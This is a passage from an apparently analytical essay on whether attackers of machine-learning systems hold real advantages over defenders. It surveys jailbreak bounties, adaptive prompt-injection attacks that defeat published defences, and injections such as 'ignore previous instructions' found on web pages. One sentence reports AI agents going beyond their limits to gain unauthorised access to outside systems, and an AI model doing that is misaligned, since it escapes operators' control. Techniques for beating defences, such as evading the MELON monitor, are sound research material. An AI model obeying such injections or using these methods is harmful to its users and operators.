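| One classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% |
| Cheap check, then larger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% |

The four complete breaks of the older system took an average of 27 hours, by the attackers' own estimates. The one complete break of its successor took 100 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the paid competition, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious break, which took 30 hours to find.

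The final version's saving in computation is much clearer than its improvement in security. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 serious breaks. If every query had the same independent chance of success, a system no more secure than the older one would still have had one break or none about 12% of the time. There are also too few results to show that the final version is safer than the two systems before it. But it needs less than a twentieth of the older system's computation and refuses only 0.05% of ordinary requests, so it is practical for Anthropic to run it on all its traffic.

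Some jailbreaks also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32.3% with another. They are not much reassured by this, because the difference between the two suggests that someone could find a jailbreak that lowers the model's performance less.

Human testing of the final version alone would have taken one person about ten months of full-time work. Few ordinary organisations could pay for that much testing of one safeguard, although those that rent the model benefit from the results.

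### How long an expert needs

Google and Anthropic designed these tests themselves and chose what to publish. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from several companies, often in partnership with them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of this work. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, but some took far longer to find than others.

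The clearest example comes from two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts tried to make each one answer questions about biological misuse. This took 10 minutes on the earlier system, where a publicly known technique worked, and more than seven hours on the later one, which required a new technique. The resulting jailbreaks worked about equally well, so the stronger safeguards didn't prevent a jailbreak, but finding one took around 40 times as much expert time.

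Part of the difference in how well models resist jailbreaks comes from choices that companies make. AISI found that some recent models were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took many hours of specialist work to break. *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly puts the time needed at about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and about five hours for others.

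A model's defences can also be strong on one subject and weak on another. Companies have concentrated on preventing biological misuse, and AISI often found it much easier to get answers to other malicious requests. A monitor built to recognise questions about pathogens may not stop a request for help with fraud.

The hours show how much time one skilled team needed. They are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 27 or 100 hours, because the attackers, questions and definitions of success were different. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, which would put off many casual attackers. But a state agency could easily spare an expert for a day. Once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, other people may need only minutes to reuse it, until the company blocks it.

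Later results from 2026 suggest that a skilled team can still break well-funded safeguards. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. In February 2026, AISI had also announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools become common, hours of expert work will be a poorer measure of what an attack requires.

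### The same attacks on different models

When two models are tested separately, the one that does better may only have faced weaker attackers. Using the same attacks on both rules this out. Google did this with its 1,799 old prompts, and Anthropic did it when it compared a model with and without classifiers. Both comparisons show a large benefit from the developer's work, but each covers only one company's products.

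AISI made a wider comparison using attacks from a public competition it had run with the security company Gray Swan AI. It measured how often the attacks succeeded against a range of models and compared the results with the models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, so a company does not get a secure model just by making a more capable one. Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at Google, where models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack because they also followed the attacker's instructions.

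AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that companies put into building, testing and deploying them. This fits the evidence, and the comparison rules out general capability as the main explanation. But the comparison did not include what each company had spent, so the link with spending rests on AISI's knowledge of the companies.

A shared set of attacks also biases comparisons between models, because a model may resist an attack merely by being different from the one it was developed against. Google's 18% is an example, since Gemini 2.5 did well against text prepared for its predecessor and much worse once attackers could work on it directly. Such comparisons are most useful for judging how well a defence protects against people who copy existing attacks, who may be most attackers.

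### Tesla and the limits of control

Tesla's money does not give it the same control over attackers. In 2019, Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, published a study of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The researchers put a few small stickers on the road, and a Tesla test car treated them as a lane marking and steered towards the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern, because a driver could take over at any time with the steering wheel or brakes.

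The demonstration shows that a rich company's product had a flaw. White-hat researchers found the flaw and published their results, so the demonstration is not evidence that criminals knew about it or would have had a use for it.

Still, the two companies named in the first premise differ in where their models run. Google runs its large models on its own computers, where it can count queries, close accounts and change a safeguard without telling anyone. Tesla's models run in its cars, so a buyer can study them as freely as outsiders studied Cylance's antivirus software, and nothing like Facebook's automation layer limits how many road markings the buyer can test. Tesla can send its cars a software update after learning of a flaw, but it may not learn of one that an attacker finds in private.

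Tesla has changed its software many times since 2019, so the sticker attack from that year is weak evidence of how its cars would behave now. The results from Google and Anthropic concern language models, and what capable staff achieved there does not show how well Tesla has protected its cars.

### Early access to strong models

Well-resourced defenders may also get better tools before anyone else. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber abilities of its model GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. An organisation in that group could use the model to search its own software for flaws and fix them before attackers had an equally good tool.

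How long this advantage lasts depends partly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot close an attacker's account or repair a copy already on the attacker's computer. AISI also found that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the best closed models. On cyber tasks, the open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed GLM-5.2 on a broader range of abilities that July and found it similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

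If the same delay applied to GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model would match its cyber abilities between about January and April 2027. This is an extrapolation, and not all new models fit the pattern. AISI's trends report calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare for abilities attackers do not yet have. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that the smaller gap leaves cyber defenders less time.

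The organisations that OpenAI selects benefit first from the head start. The rest of the market benefits if those organisations find and repair flaws in widely used software, but a small company's own mistakes are likely to remain unfixed. Some attackers may not have to wait either, because they could jailbreak a restricted model, steal a tester's account or, in the case of a powerful state, build their own model.

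Skill at cyber tasks does not translate directly into skill at attacking machine-learning models. AISI's tasks involve finding and exploiting flaws in code and breaking into simulated networks. Someone attacking a spam classifier or an email assistant needs an input that the classifier will mislabel or instructions that the assistant will follow, and may not need to exploit any faulty code.

The two skills could be connected, because language models already write attacks on other language models, as in Google's Actor-Critic method, and a stronger model might write better ones. Researchers could test this by changing only the model that writes the attacks and measuring how often those attacks succeed against the same target. The estimate of four to seven months comes from cyber tasks, so the delay for attacks on models could be shorter or longer.

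## Whether attackers really have no deadline

A company that sells an AI assistant eventually has to stop testing it and release it. Someone who wants to attack the assistant can begin that day and continue for years. This is the argument's third premise, and it combines two advantages: the attacker sees the defence before choosing an attack and has more time.

### Choosing last

Game theory gives the advantage of choosing last an exact form. Let d be a defence, a an attack and L(d, a) the defender's loss when they meet. The defender wants a small loss and the attacker wants a large one. If the defender chooses first, the attacker can pick whichever attack does that defence the most damage, so the defender should choose the defence whose worst case is mildest. If the attacker chooses first, the defender can pick the best reply. The defender never does worse by choosing last:

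max over a of [min over d of L(d, a)] ≤ min over d of [max over a of L(d, a)]

For any attack a′ and any defence d′, the best reply to a′ gives a loss of at most L(d′, a′), because d′ is one of the possible replies. The worst attack on d′ gives a loss of at least L(d′, a′), because a′ is one of the possible attacks. So no best-reply loss can exceed any worst-case loss, which proves the inequality.

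Suppose a spam filter has time to check either the text or the pictures in a message, but not both, and a spammer can put an advert in either. The loss is 1 if the advert gets through and 0 otherwise.

| | Advert in the text | Advert in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Filter checks text | 0 | 1 |
| Filter checks pictures | 1 | 0 |

If the filter's maker commits first and the spammer knows the choice, the advert always gets through, but if the maker knows where the advert is before choosing, the filter always stops it. If the filter tosses a coin for each message, half the adverts get through wherever the spammer puts them. The coin helps only because the spammer cannot see how it lands, and it gives little protection against repeated attempts, since a spammer who sends ten copies gets at least one through 99.9% of the time.

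The order in which attackers and defenders choose does not always matter. A filter that could check both text and pictures would stop every advert regardless of who chose first, and the two sides of the inequality would be equal. How much attackers gain by choosing last therefore depends on whether a single defence can handle every attack without unacceptable drawbacks.

Attackers also moved last in a 2020 malware contest, and the best of them took full advantage of it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how one set of contestants submitted detectors, and another set then tried to disguise 50 malicious programs, testing them on the detectors as they worked. The winning detector, which had a layer designed to counter attackers who query it repeatedly, stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. But the winning attackers got all 50 programs past every detector with the simple trick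 of embedding each one inside another program.

### Testing defences that researchers have published

In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested defences against adversarial examples from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They found that most proposed defences hid the gradient, and that an attacker could easily get around this, according to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024).

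If a defence rounds off the pixel values or adds random noise, the calculated gradient may be zero or meaningless. The attack then fails and the defence appears strong, although the images that fool the model still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient and find those images.

Carlini gives a later example in an undated talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A defence presented at a top security conference classified ordinary images with 92% accuracy. Its makers' own attack raised accuracy to 100% on the images tested, instead of lowering it. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. He says he can tell within two days whether any defence for image classifiers works. Most companies could find two days before a release, so such defences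 fail because their makers lack someone who knows how to test them, not because they lack time.

Carlini doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, explain why. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label and no pixel has changed by more than a fixed amount, often 8 steps on a scale of 255. No formula defines a harmful answer from a chatbot, and the attacker may write anything at any length. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, but the judge can make mistakes, and an attack may fool it. A defence that used the same judge to block answers would get a perfect score whether or not it worked.

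Searching for attacks on language models is also harder. Text consists of separate words or parts of words, so an attacker cannot change it by tiny amounts like a pixel, and gradients give less guidance. Rando and colleagues report that the best attacks now often come from human experts. Experts take longer to devise an attack than a standard program takes to find one, so the premise about time is stronger for language models than for image classifiers.

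In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the original evaluations of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Those evaluations had typically used a fixed set of old attacks, or a general-purpose attack program that nobody had adjusted to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks. In one method, a language model proposed attacks and learned from the score each received. In another, a search, one model rewrote the most promising attacks and a second model rated the results. The table covers seven of the defences, all protecting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a simulated office where an assistant reads messages that may contain an attacker's instructions. The fixed attack is the standard one for that simulation. The last column gives the median number of queries before the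 search first succeeded, excluding tasks where it never did.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |

Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The next four defences in the table are classifiers that look for attacks.

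The other five defences did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported success rate of 2%, which rose to 96% under the adaptive search. Adaptive jailbreaks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. StruQ and Data Sentinel, which both guard against prompt injection, failed in every case tested.

Attacks on MELON show how much an attacker can gain from knowing the defence. MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise the material. If the assistant takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from the attacker's text, and MELON raises an alarm. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the assistant, the search for successful attacks succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON. Given a full description, it produced texts that told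 the assistant to ignore the attacker's instructions when summarising, and the rate rose to 95%. Being able to study the defence before attacking added 19 percentage points, but most of the attacks would have succeeded without it.

The results were less one-sided with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the assistant. The fixed attack never succeeded, while the search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would raise these rates, which is plausible but untested. Some of the classifiers also greatly reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Gemini completed 74% of these tasks without a defence and only 39% with Protect AI or PIGuard.

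They also left out one family of defences because the attack was bound to fail against it in most of the tasks they had selected. With these defences, the assistant plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so an attacker's instructions arrive too late to change the plan. Such a defence can be public from the start and still work, like the filter that checks both text and pictures. But it suits only some tasks, because an assistant that must read an email to find out what to do next cannot plan everything in advance.

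Researchers and contestants broke all of these defences, so the results support only the claim that attack is ahead of defence, which Lohn made in 2020 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy among the search's tricks that was completely new to the literature or the internet, so an attacker would not have needed better techniques than researchers had to beat these defences.

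### The price of another attempt

Time is useful to an attacker mainly because it allows more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance of working on each attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, and more than a 99.99% chance in 10,000. An attacker with unlimited attempts will almost certainly succeed eventually, as long as the chance per attempt is not zero.

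Now suppose that after each failed attempt there is a 1% chance that the company closes the attacker's account. Any given attempt succeeds with probability 0.001 and loses the account with probability 0.999 × 0.01, or 0.00999. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance that the account succeeds before the company closes it is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00999) ≈ 9%

The attacker needs an average of about 11 accounts per success. If the chance of losing the account after a failure is 10%, the number rises to about 101. Waiting longer does not change these figures, because the attacker runs out of accounts rather than time. Facebook's limits on automated queries work in a similar way.

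Real attempts are not independent. An attacker may learn from each failure, which makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, but a thousand variations on one idea may all fail for the same reason. The formula is still a useful guide to what a defence can achieve without being unbreakable.

Nasr and colleagues ran a public competition as part of their study, with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and the paper reports that they collectively beat every challenge. On 29 tasks that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69% within 800 queries. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search, so much of the crowd's advantage came from its size.

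Most submissions, however, failed. In the test of MELON with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons before it answers, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it. If we treat the submissions as independent, an attacker would need about six attempts for an even chance of success without MELON and about 173 with it. If each failure carried a 1% risk of losing the account, the attacker would use an average of about one account per success without MELON and three or four with it. These figures are rough because contestants differed in skill and could learn from earlier attempts. MELON also lowered the success rate unusually far. With several other defences, the rate was often higher than without them.

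The competition's tables show a 0.0% success rate for a few challenges, which seems to conflict with the claim that attackers beat every challenge. Rounding could explain this if there were very many submissions. The competition also defined success more strictly than the main results did, because the assistant had to complete the user's task as well as the attacker's.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately disregarded how expensive each defence was to break, arguing that a defence does not provide real security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. That standard is sensible for a defence that claims to stop everyone, but a criminal has to pay for the processors and will compare the bill with the likely income.

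Eykholt and colleagues object to tests that give the attacker unlimited access, because these tests seldom let the defender notice and block suspicious queries.

Their main example is a 2023 paper about a hospital worker who wants to look at a patient's record without alerting a detector. The worker makes other requests to disguise the forbidden one, which requires knowing who else has been opening records. An average week's log contains about 82,500 requests. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that an attacker who knew just 30% of them would know about 24,700, whereas a doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe only 140. Waiting would not help, because the detector examines each week's log separately.

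### Six weeks with ten phishing pages

The 2021 phishing contest, in which teams had to get ten pages past seven detectors, provides a rare record of how long attacks take. It ran for 42 days, from 6 August to 17 September. Four teams got perfect scores, and the rules ranked them by how few queries they had made. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the dates of these teams' submissions from the organisers.

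| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, two scientists at Kaspersky | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3rd, one person | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The winning team used the fewest queries, but the person in third place spent far less time. That person worked alone for 12 days, while the winning team of two worked for 42. That is 12 person-days against 84, a sevenfold difference, although Apruzzese and colleagues describe it as eightfold.

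Both numbers are upper limits on the time spent working. The winners said they had waited to see how others did, and they made their first submission on day 31. On the final day, seven hours after the second-placed team had finished, they submitted nine pages that beat every detector. They had probably done much of the preparation earlier, but nobody outside the team knows how much. The 84 person-days therefore include a lot of waiting. The third-place result is more informative because it shows that one skilled person needed at most 12 days. A company could commission a test of that length before a release, so the attacker's advantage here did not depend on having years to work.

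Attackers could, however, spend more time to make fewer queries. The winners used expert knowledge of web pages and made 47% fewer queries than the person in third place. The fourth-placed team's apparently automated attack needed many queries but little human effort. The automated approach takes less work when the detector answers queries without restriction. If a company closes accounts after suspicious queries, a patient expert who makes only a few has a better chance. The third premise is most convincing in that situation, though the contest did not penalize suspicious queries.

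The winners also benefited from waiting because a public leaderboard showed them the score they had to beat. Attackers can similarly wait for information, by reading new papers and downloading the code that researchers release. This may well give them an operational lead over companies that have not read the same papers. But an attacker who waits for researchers to publish a method is behind the researchers on that method.

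### Deadlines for attackers and researchers

Criminals are under some pressure to act quickly. A phishing page earns money only until it appears on blocklists, and a phisher who spends 12 days perfecting one page could have made many crude ones instead. Spammers are under similar pressure, according to Apruzzese and colleagues. Hardly anyone who sees an advert for fake sunglasses buys a pair, so posting slowly to avoid detection would rarely be profitable.

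A rival may also find the same weakness and use it so carelessly that the company fixes it. How often this happens is unclear, but the risk gives an attacker a reason not to save a good method for later.

Using an attack can also reveal it. Konstantin Berlin, a security executive at Sophos, bet on Twitter that his company would block most published attacks "within a few hours" if someone used them on a large scale, and that the attacker would then have to rewrite the tool that produced them. This was his opinion, and he gave no test results with it. A method used on only a few victims might survive much longer.

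Companies that host language models often fix them as soon as someone reports a new attack, according to Rando and colleagues. An attacker who uses a jailbreak widely will therefore probably lose it sooner than one who uses it rarely. A state agency interested in a single target could easily limit its use, but a criminal who sells access could not, because any customer might expose the jailbreak.

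These repairs also limit what we can conclude from the inequality, since it describes a single round. An attacker has to respond when a company changes its defence, and the company can respond once an attack becomes known, so each side repeatedly gets to choose last. Over many rounds, the advantage goes to whoever notices and reacts faster, and how quickly the company can change the product after release matters more than the release date.

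Researchers have deadlines as well, because conferences set submission dates. Eykholt and colleagues complain that reviewers ask for more tests of a defence than its authors can run in the short review period. Success in research also depends on doing something new. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that academics do not usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution. Attack papers therefore tend to break many at once. More than thirty published defences against adversarial examples have failed under later testing.

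A spammer may have good reason to spend six months on one company's spam filter, while a researcher has little reason to. This is the best argument that extra time could make attackers more knowledgeable than researchers. Most of what the spammer learned would probably be specific to that filter, such as which words it ignores or how many messages it allows per hour. That knowledge could be very profitable even if it included no method worth presenting at a conference. Six months of close work might also reveal something general, but we can't tell how often that happens from the difference in deadlines alone.

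### Machines that do the research

If machines could develop attacks, both sides would need less human labour. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure whether language models could break published defences without help. They searched more than 600,000 papers and found 51 working implementations of defences for image classifiers. Most of the other candidates would not run even after a few hours of effort. The team added 24 simplified defences from a course that teaches people to break them.

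For each defence, the language model received the code and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that altered the images within a fixed limit. An attack succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 real implementations (about 21%) and 13 of the 24 course exercises. Its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of the exercises but only 6 or 9 of the real implementations (the paper gives both numbers).

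The method had four steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and made 22 of those suitable for calculating gradients. It then carried out a simple one-step attack on 13 and a full attack on 11, so most of its failures happened before the attack itself began. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, largely because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

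The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Even at the highest price, attacking all 51 real implementations would have cost about $190. An attacker could therefore afford many failures if they could test the defence in private.

These results are from March 2025, and better programming ability should remove obstacles such as old software libraries. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents could improve the attack methods themselves. The agents had access to more than 30 published methods and a program that scored new ones. They repeatedly proposed a method, tested it and used the result to plan the next, usually without human help. In a test against a large model trained to resist prompt injection, the best resulting method succeeded every time, while the best earlier automated method succeeded 82% of the time.

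The agents made most of this progress by combining and adjusting existing methods, and they rarely produced new ideas. They did much worse when they started with a single published method instead of the whole library, even though they could search the internet. So far, this kind of automation depends heavily on published research. A criminal who used it could quickly become better at attacks without discovering much that would surprise a specialist. But the experiments show that privately improving a public method no longer requires months of expert labour.

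The methods in *Claudini* also need the target model's parameters to calculate gradients. A company always has the parameters of its own model and can let agents attack it day and night before release, which makes a release date less of a handicap. *Claudini* recommends such tests as a minimum standard for new defences.

Attackers can do the same to an open-weight model and continue long after its release, though this takes computing time. Automation can also speed up queries to a company-hosted model, but the company can still close the accounts that send them.

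## What attackers have been found doing in logs, databases and surveys

Contestants know their queries are being counted, but attackers outside contests leave a record only when a defender keeps logs, a victim answers a survey or an incident becomes public. Each kind of record is incomplete, so it matters how the people who compiled it looked for attacks.

### Phishing pages that a detector found doubtful

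Apruzzese and colleagues found the cropped and blurred logos described at the start by searching one security company's logs. They wanted to know whether the company's phishing detector received adversarial examples in ordinary use. They limited the search to the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain.

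Two of the researchers independently went through screenshots of the uncertain pages, looking for possible adversarial examples, and met regularly to settle disagreements. They stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 screenshots, or half the pile. Only about one page in 46 looked like a possible attempt to fool the model. The other 4,500 pages they reviewed had confused the detector because they looked unlike anything in its training data. Some showed a company's new logo, for example, and others imitated sites such as Netflix, whose background keeps changing.

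The authors then sorted the 100 pages by tactic. The numbers add up to 147 because many pages used more than one.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Altered style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropped image | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or images | 10 |
| Pattern in the background | 8 |
| Misspelled or disguised "log in" words | 6 |
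| Part of the image masked | 3 |

Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name. Nothing in the sample pointed to a gradient-based attack, and a person could carry out every tactic in the table by hand. Apruzzese and colleagues could not rule gradients out, but they suggest that digital forensics might one day show whether a blur was calculated. They have put the 100 screenshots online for anyone to re-examine.

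The study's main limit is that it covered only pages the detector was unsure about, not those the system had allowed or blocked automatically. A good gradient-based attack gives a clear score, as Lohn's doctored photograph did. In the 2021 phishing contest, a page counted as a success only if its phishing probability fell below 0.1. If a phisher had done equally well against the commercial detector, the page would probably have been allowed automatically, without reaching an analyst. The sample therefore consists of attacks that only partly worked, while advanced methods would be most likely to appear among attacks that fully worked.

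Reviewers who inspect pages by eye are also more likely to find tricks that people can see. If an attacker had changed a page's pixels too slightly to notice, the reviewers would have seen an ordinary phishing page and might have attributed the detector's uncertainty to something else.

The study is good evidence that phishers could make a commercial detector uncertain without any mathematics, but much weaker evidence that none of them used mathematics. A better sample for testing the second claim would be pages that the detector confidently allowed and that customers later reported as phishing. The company could check whether a small, random change to such a page, such as resaving its image at a different quality, made the detector flag it. A finely calculated alteration often depends on exact pixel values, so the random change might stop it from working, but a cropped logo would stay cropped.

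### What practitioners had met

A survey can cover many products, while logs cover one at a time. It can also reveal attacks that never reached the news. In *Why do so?*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) describe the incidents known from the media as "a somewhat biased picture of all threats", because they include only those that had a public impact or happened to come out, so they sent practitioners an anonymous questionnaire. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* reports the full results of this survey of 139 people.

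The questionnaire asked whether the respondent had ever experienced a "circumvention" of an AI-based workflow, product or system. It put this question before it described any particular attack, so as not to suggest an answer. Twenty-four people, or 17.3%, said yes, and eight of them had seen it happen more than four times. The researchers then asked what had happened, and the replies were much less dramatic than the 17.3% suggests:

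- Five described attacks on machine learning, which is 3.6% of all respondents.
- Nine gave no details or were too vague to classify, such as "brute force attacks".
- Six described data breaches, which probably had nothing to do with a model.
- Four described ordinary computer crime, such as criminals using the company's machines to generate cryptocurrency.

Three of the five attacks were evasion. In one, job applicants sent spam to learn how to do well in an automated selection process. In the other two, autonomous vehicles misread images and planned dangerous paths, but the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. The remaining two attacks were poisoning. One respondent said only that somebody had retrained systems to give false outputs. Another said that a partner company's employees, whose job was to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or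 sabotaged the work.

Excluding the two doubtful vehicle cases, three of the 139 respondents, or about 2%, had met a deliberate attack on a model. Counting those two cases and all nine unclear replies as attacks would raise the total to 14, or 10%. The labellers' sabotage required access and a grievance but no technical skill, and the job applicants learned by trial and error.

Some attacks came up only later in the questionnaire, when respondents explained which threats worried them. One had seen users test which comments triggered the company's spam and abuse filters and then share what they learned. This is evasion by repeated queries, and it is not among the five. Another respondent described an accident that looked like poisoning. A badly configured filter had left one family of malware over-represented, which made a new model worse than the last.

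As that example suggests, practitioners may mistake accidents for attacks, but they may also dismiss real attacks as accidents. Only 28.7% of the respondents said they knew about adversarial machine learning, and someone who has never heard of an attack is unlikely to report one. On the other hand, the participants may have had more experience of attacks than most. Nine other people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, had not been exposed to the subject or thought it irrelevant to their field.

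The survey found no significant link between whether respondents had encountered a circumvention and their organisation's size, industry or years of using machine learning. If attackers concentrated on large firms with valuable models, there should be some link. But only 24 respondents had encountered any circumvention, and most of the circumventions were not attacks on a model, so the survey could easily have missed a link.

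In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, the same group (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) later combined earlier reports with newly gathered cases in a database of 32 AI security incidents. Many of these happened because an organisation had not followed established good practice in security and privacy. For attacks on the AI itself, the researchers thought access controls might help somewhat, but they found little scientific work on other countermeasures.

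The thirty-two incidents show that such things happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many systems they came from. The prominence of ordinary lapses matters more here, because an attacker who can exploit a lapse doesn't need an unpublished method. Exploiting one therefore doesn't reveal whether the attacker has such a method.

### Incident databases

Few entries in public databases of AI failures concern deliberate attacks on models. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six, so at most 0.5% of the reports matched either term.

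A keyword search can easily miss cases, because a journalist who writes about people tricking a spam filter has little reason to use either search term. The search also took place before chatbots became widely used, so its results include almost nothing about jailbreaks or prompt injection.

The evidence on language models in 2026 is less clear. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, published in September, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and companies to work out how organisations should report attacks on AI agents, systems that use tools and take a series of steps towards a goal. They plot figures from an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in which a large share of recorded AI incidents now involves language models and agents, and a significant share of those concerns security. Yet they also write that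 research on the security of AI and agents has produced "relatively few documented operational incidents" alongside an extensive academic literature.

Part of the explanation is that security entries include vulnerabilities as well as attacks. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit. When a researcher finds one in a product such as GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, it may receive a number in a public catalogue even if no criminal has ever used it. The catalogue may therefore be growing because researchers are finding more flaws.

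Some AI security incidents are caused by AI agents rather than by someone attacking a model. Pustozerova and colleagues mention recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A count that includes both kinds of incident could rise steeply even if attacks on machine learning did not change.

Pustozerova and colleagues do not base "relatively few" on a new count either. For the claim that attackers prefer cheaper methods, they cite the 2022 phishing study and the 32 incidents collected by Grosse and colleagues. Their paper is best read as the judgement of well-placed people, including Microsoft and IBM staff, that the earlier findings still held in September 2026. They also write that attackers increasingly target agents, and they expect the potential harm to grow as agents gain more freedom to act.

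Even a careful investigator may be unable to tell whether an attack caused an agent's failure. The text that misled the agent may exist only while the agent is running, and if the operator has not saved it, the investigator can see only that the agent did something strange. European law will require operators of some systems to keep logs for at least six months, but it does not specify that the logs must include tool calls or changes to the agent's memory. An attacker who plants false memories slowly could also take longer than the period for which logs are kept. The legal duty to report a serious incident depends on harm, so it does not cover an attack that someone stopped in time.

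### Instructions hidden in web pages

Prompt injection on public web pages is easier to count, because researchers can search the pages without anyone's permission. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. That half included 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

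The team searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", and found 27,860 matches. More than half were false alarms, many of them in tutorials and articles about prompt injection. After manual checks, 12,075 real injections remained, on 285 hosts and 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The team then added cases from Censys and Shodan, which scan machines connected to the internet, bringing the total to 15,387.

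The table shows what the injections were apparently for. Some had more than one purpose, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system, mostly by demanding nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Revealing that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 |
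| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing information | 13 |

Few of the people who wrote these injections resemble the attackers in the argument. Site operators had put 78.4% of the injections in their own pages, many of them to keep AI companies from copying their material. The clearest attackers were behind 13 attempts at theft, nine aimed at the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message) and four at other secrets. Commands appeared in 157 injections, and some would delete files or database tables if a system ran them.

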